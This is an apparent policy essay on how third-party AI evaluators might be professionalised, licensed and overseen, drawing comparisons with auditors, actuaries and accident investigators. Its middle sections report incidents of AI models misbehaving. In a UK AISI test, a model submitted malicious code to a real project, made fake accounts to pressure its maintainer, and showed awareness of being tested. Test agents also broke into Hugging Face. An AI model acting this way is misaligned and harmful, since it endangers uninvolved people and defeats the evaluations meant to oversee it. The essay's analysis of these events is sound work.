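Frontier evaluators are winning Abbott's contest for jurisdiction in the workplace, since Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to METR before any accounting firm. Their role there is still advisory. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessments as a complement to developers' own work, useful for confirming claims, adding independence and filling gaps in expertise.

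Accountants have a legal advantage over the other three groups. Illinois requires its auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and California exempts licensed accountants from some of its new rules. Public opinion doesn't clearly favour any of the four groups. In a Fathom survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 56% of Americans would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop safeguards for AI, and all four groups would describe themselves that way.

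Consultancies have been the quickest to enter the market. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture can hire specialists faster than METR can open an office in every country where a client wants one, but it lacks a reputation for telling AI companies things they don't want to hear.

AI auditors will probably come to rely on technical experts the way insurance auditors rely on actuaries. An auditor of an insurance company can't judge how many policyholders will die in a given year, so they consult an actuary, but the auditor still signs the opinion and takes full responsibility for it. The Illinois law allows this arrangement, because auditors may contract with technical experts instead of employing them.

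Evaluators could benefit from working as auditors' experts, as actuaries do. Actuaries are well paid and have their own exams and disciplinary process. But the auditor decides which questions to put to the actuary, and METR's most useful discovery at Anthropic came from a question that few auditors would have thought to ask. If evaluators take on this role before they have their own standards, they may answer only the questions in the auditor's plan.

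### A test that reached a stranger

Professionals also have duties to people who did not hire them, as a bridge engineer does to everyone who crosses the bridge. In July 2026, UK AISI, a widely respected evaluator, ran a cybersecurity test that reached someone who had no part in it.

The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October it published an account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published its own, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

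The institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

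These findings about the model are valuable, but they don't settle whether the evaluators were careful enough. A model that attacks a stranger's project has behaved badly, but the evaluators had chosen to switch off its safeguards and leave it connected to the internet. They ran the test because they thought the model might be dangerous, so dangerous behaviour should not have surprised them.

Evaluators have a scientific reason to use a live connection. It makes the test more realistic, and a model in a sealed simulation is more likely to notice that it is being tested. But a live connection also puts at risk outsiders who never agreed to take part, and small risks add up over many runs. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of affecting an outsider, an evaluation of a thousand runs, about the number METR uses for one model, would have a 63% chance of affecting at least one.

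Software maintainers have faced a similar situation. Around 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether its reviewers would notice. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on human subjects, but when the maintainers found out, they felt they had been experimented on. In April 2021, one of the most senior maintainers banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

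UK AISI's case is much less serious ethically because the institute did not plan for its model to approach a real project. The ethics board's mistake is still worth learning from, because a review limited to the people a researcher plans to study will miss anyone else an AI agent finds.

Under a reasonable duty of care, evaluators would test agents in sealed systems by default. Those who need a live connection should have to justify it to someone outside the team, limit which sites the agent can reach, and require a person to approve anything it sends to an outsider. Someone should watch the test as it runs and be able to stop it. If the agent gets out anyway, the evaluators should tell the people affected immediately. These precautions take time, which evaluators never have enough of before a release. But an agent can create fake accounts in minutes, and OpenAI's agents had already broken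 into Hugging Face from a test environment that summer.

Contracts between evaluators and developers won't create this duty by themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these contracts cover access, information security, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection, which are what the two parties need from each other. The maintainer of a software project isn't a party to the contract and can't negotiate its terms. Negligence law doesn't help much after a near miss either, since a claim in England generally requires actual damage.

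### Who would investigate an evaluator

After the July test, UK AISI investigated its own incident and Anthropic investigated its model. Both were fairly frank. But UK AISI has an interest in readers focusing on the model, and Anthropic needs good relations with UK AISI, so neither was the right body to judge UK AISI's precautions.

Ministers could order a review of UK AISI, a parliamentary committee could question its directors, and its managers could discipline staff under civil service rules, but none of them specialises in the safe testing of AI agents. A nonprofit such as METR answers mainly to its board, its donors and the companies that give it access. The companies have the most power over it, which is awkward because they could use that power to punish an evaluator for being critical as well as for being careless.

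The Forum could expel a member, but the member could keep working because no developer or government requires membership. By contrast, an accountant who loses their licence can't sign an audit. California's registry of AI auditors will come closest to this kind of licensing when it opens, though it may not cover tests of what a model can do.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a fuller answer for the EU, an expert body modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors. The body would vet and approve third-party evaluators, periodically review their fitness and set standards for their conduct. It would also check the methods and results of evaluations, including those of the AI Office. This last power is the boldest part of the plan, because governments seldom volunteer to have their own testers inspected. A British equivalent would have had clear authority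 to question UK AISI about its internet connection.

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed an American body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Its paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either produce the evaluations behind AI safety claims themselves or choose who does. Giving one body both jobs would make its discipline effective, because an evaluator that lost its accreditation would also lose its funding. It would also make the body reluctant to expel evaluators, because each time it did so it would be admitting that it had been paying the wrong people.

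Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and recommends changes, but it doesn't apportion blame, and other bodies decide whether a pilot keeps their licence. People tell investigators more when those investigators can't end their careers. That candour matters at least as much in AI evaluation, because very few people understand how a test like UK AISI's went wrong. A similar body for AI evaluation would need only a small permanent staff and could start before anyone had agreed on licences, exams or a code of conduct. However, it would have to recruit most of its specialists from the organisations it might investigate.
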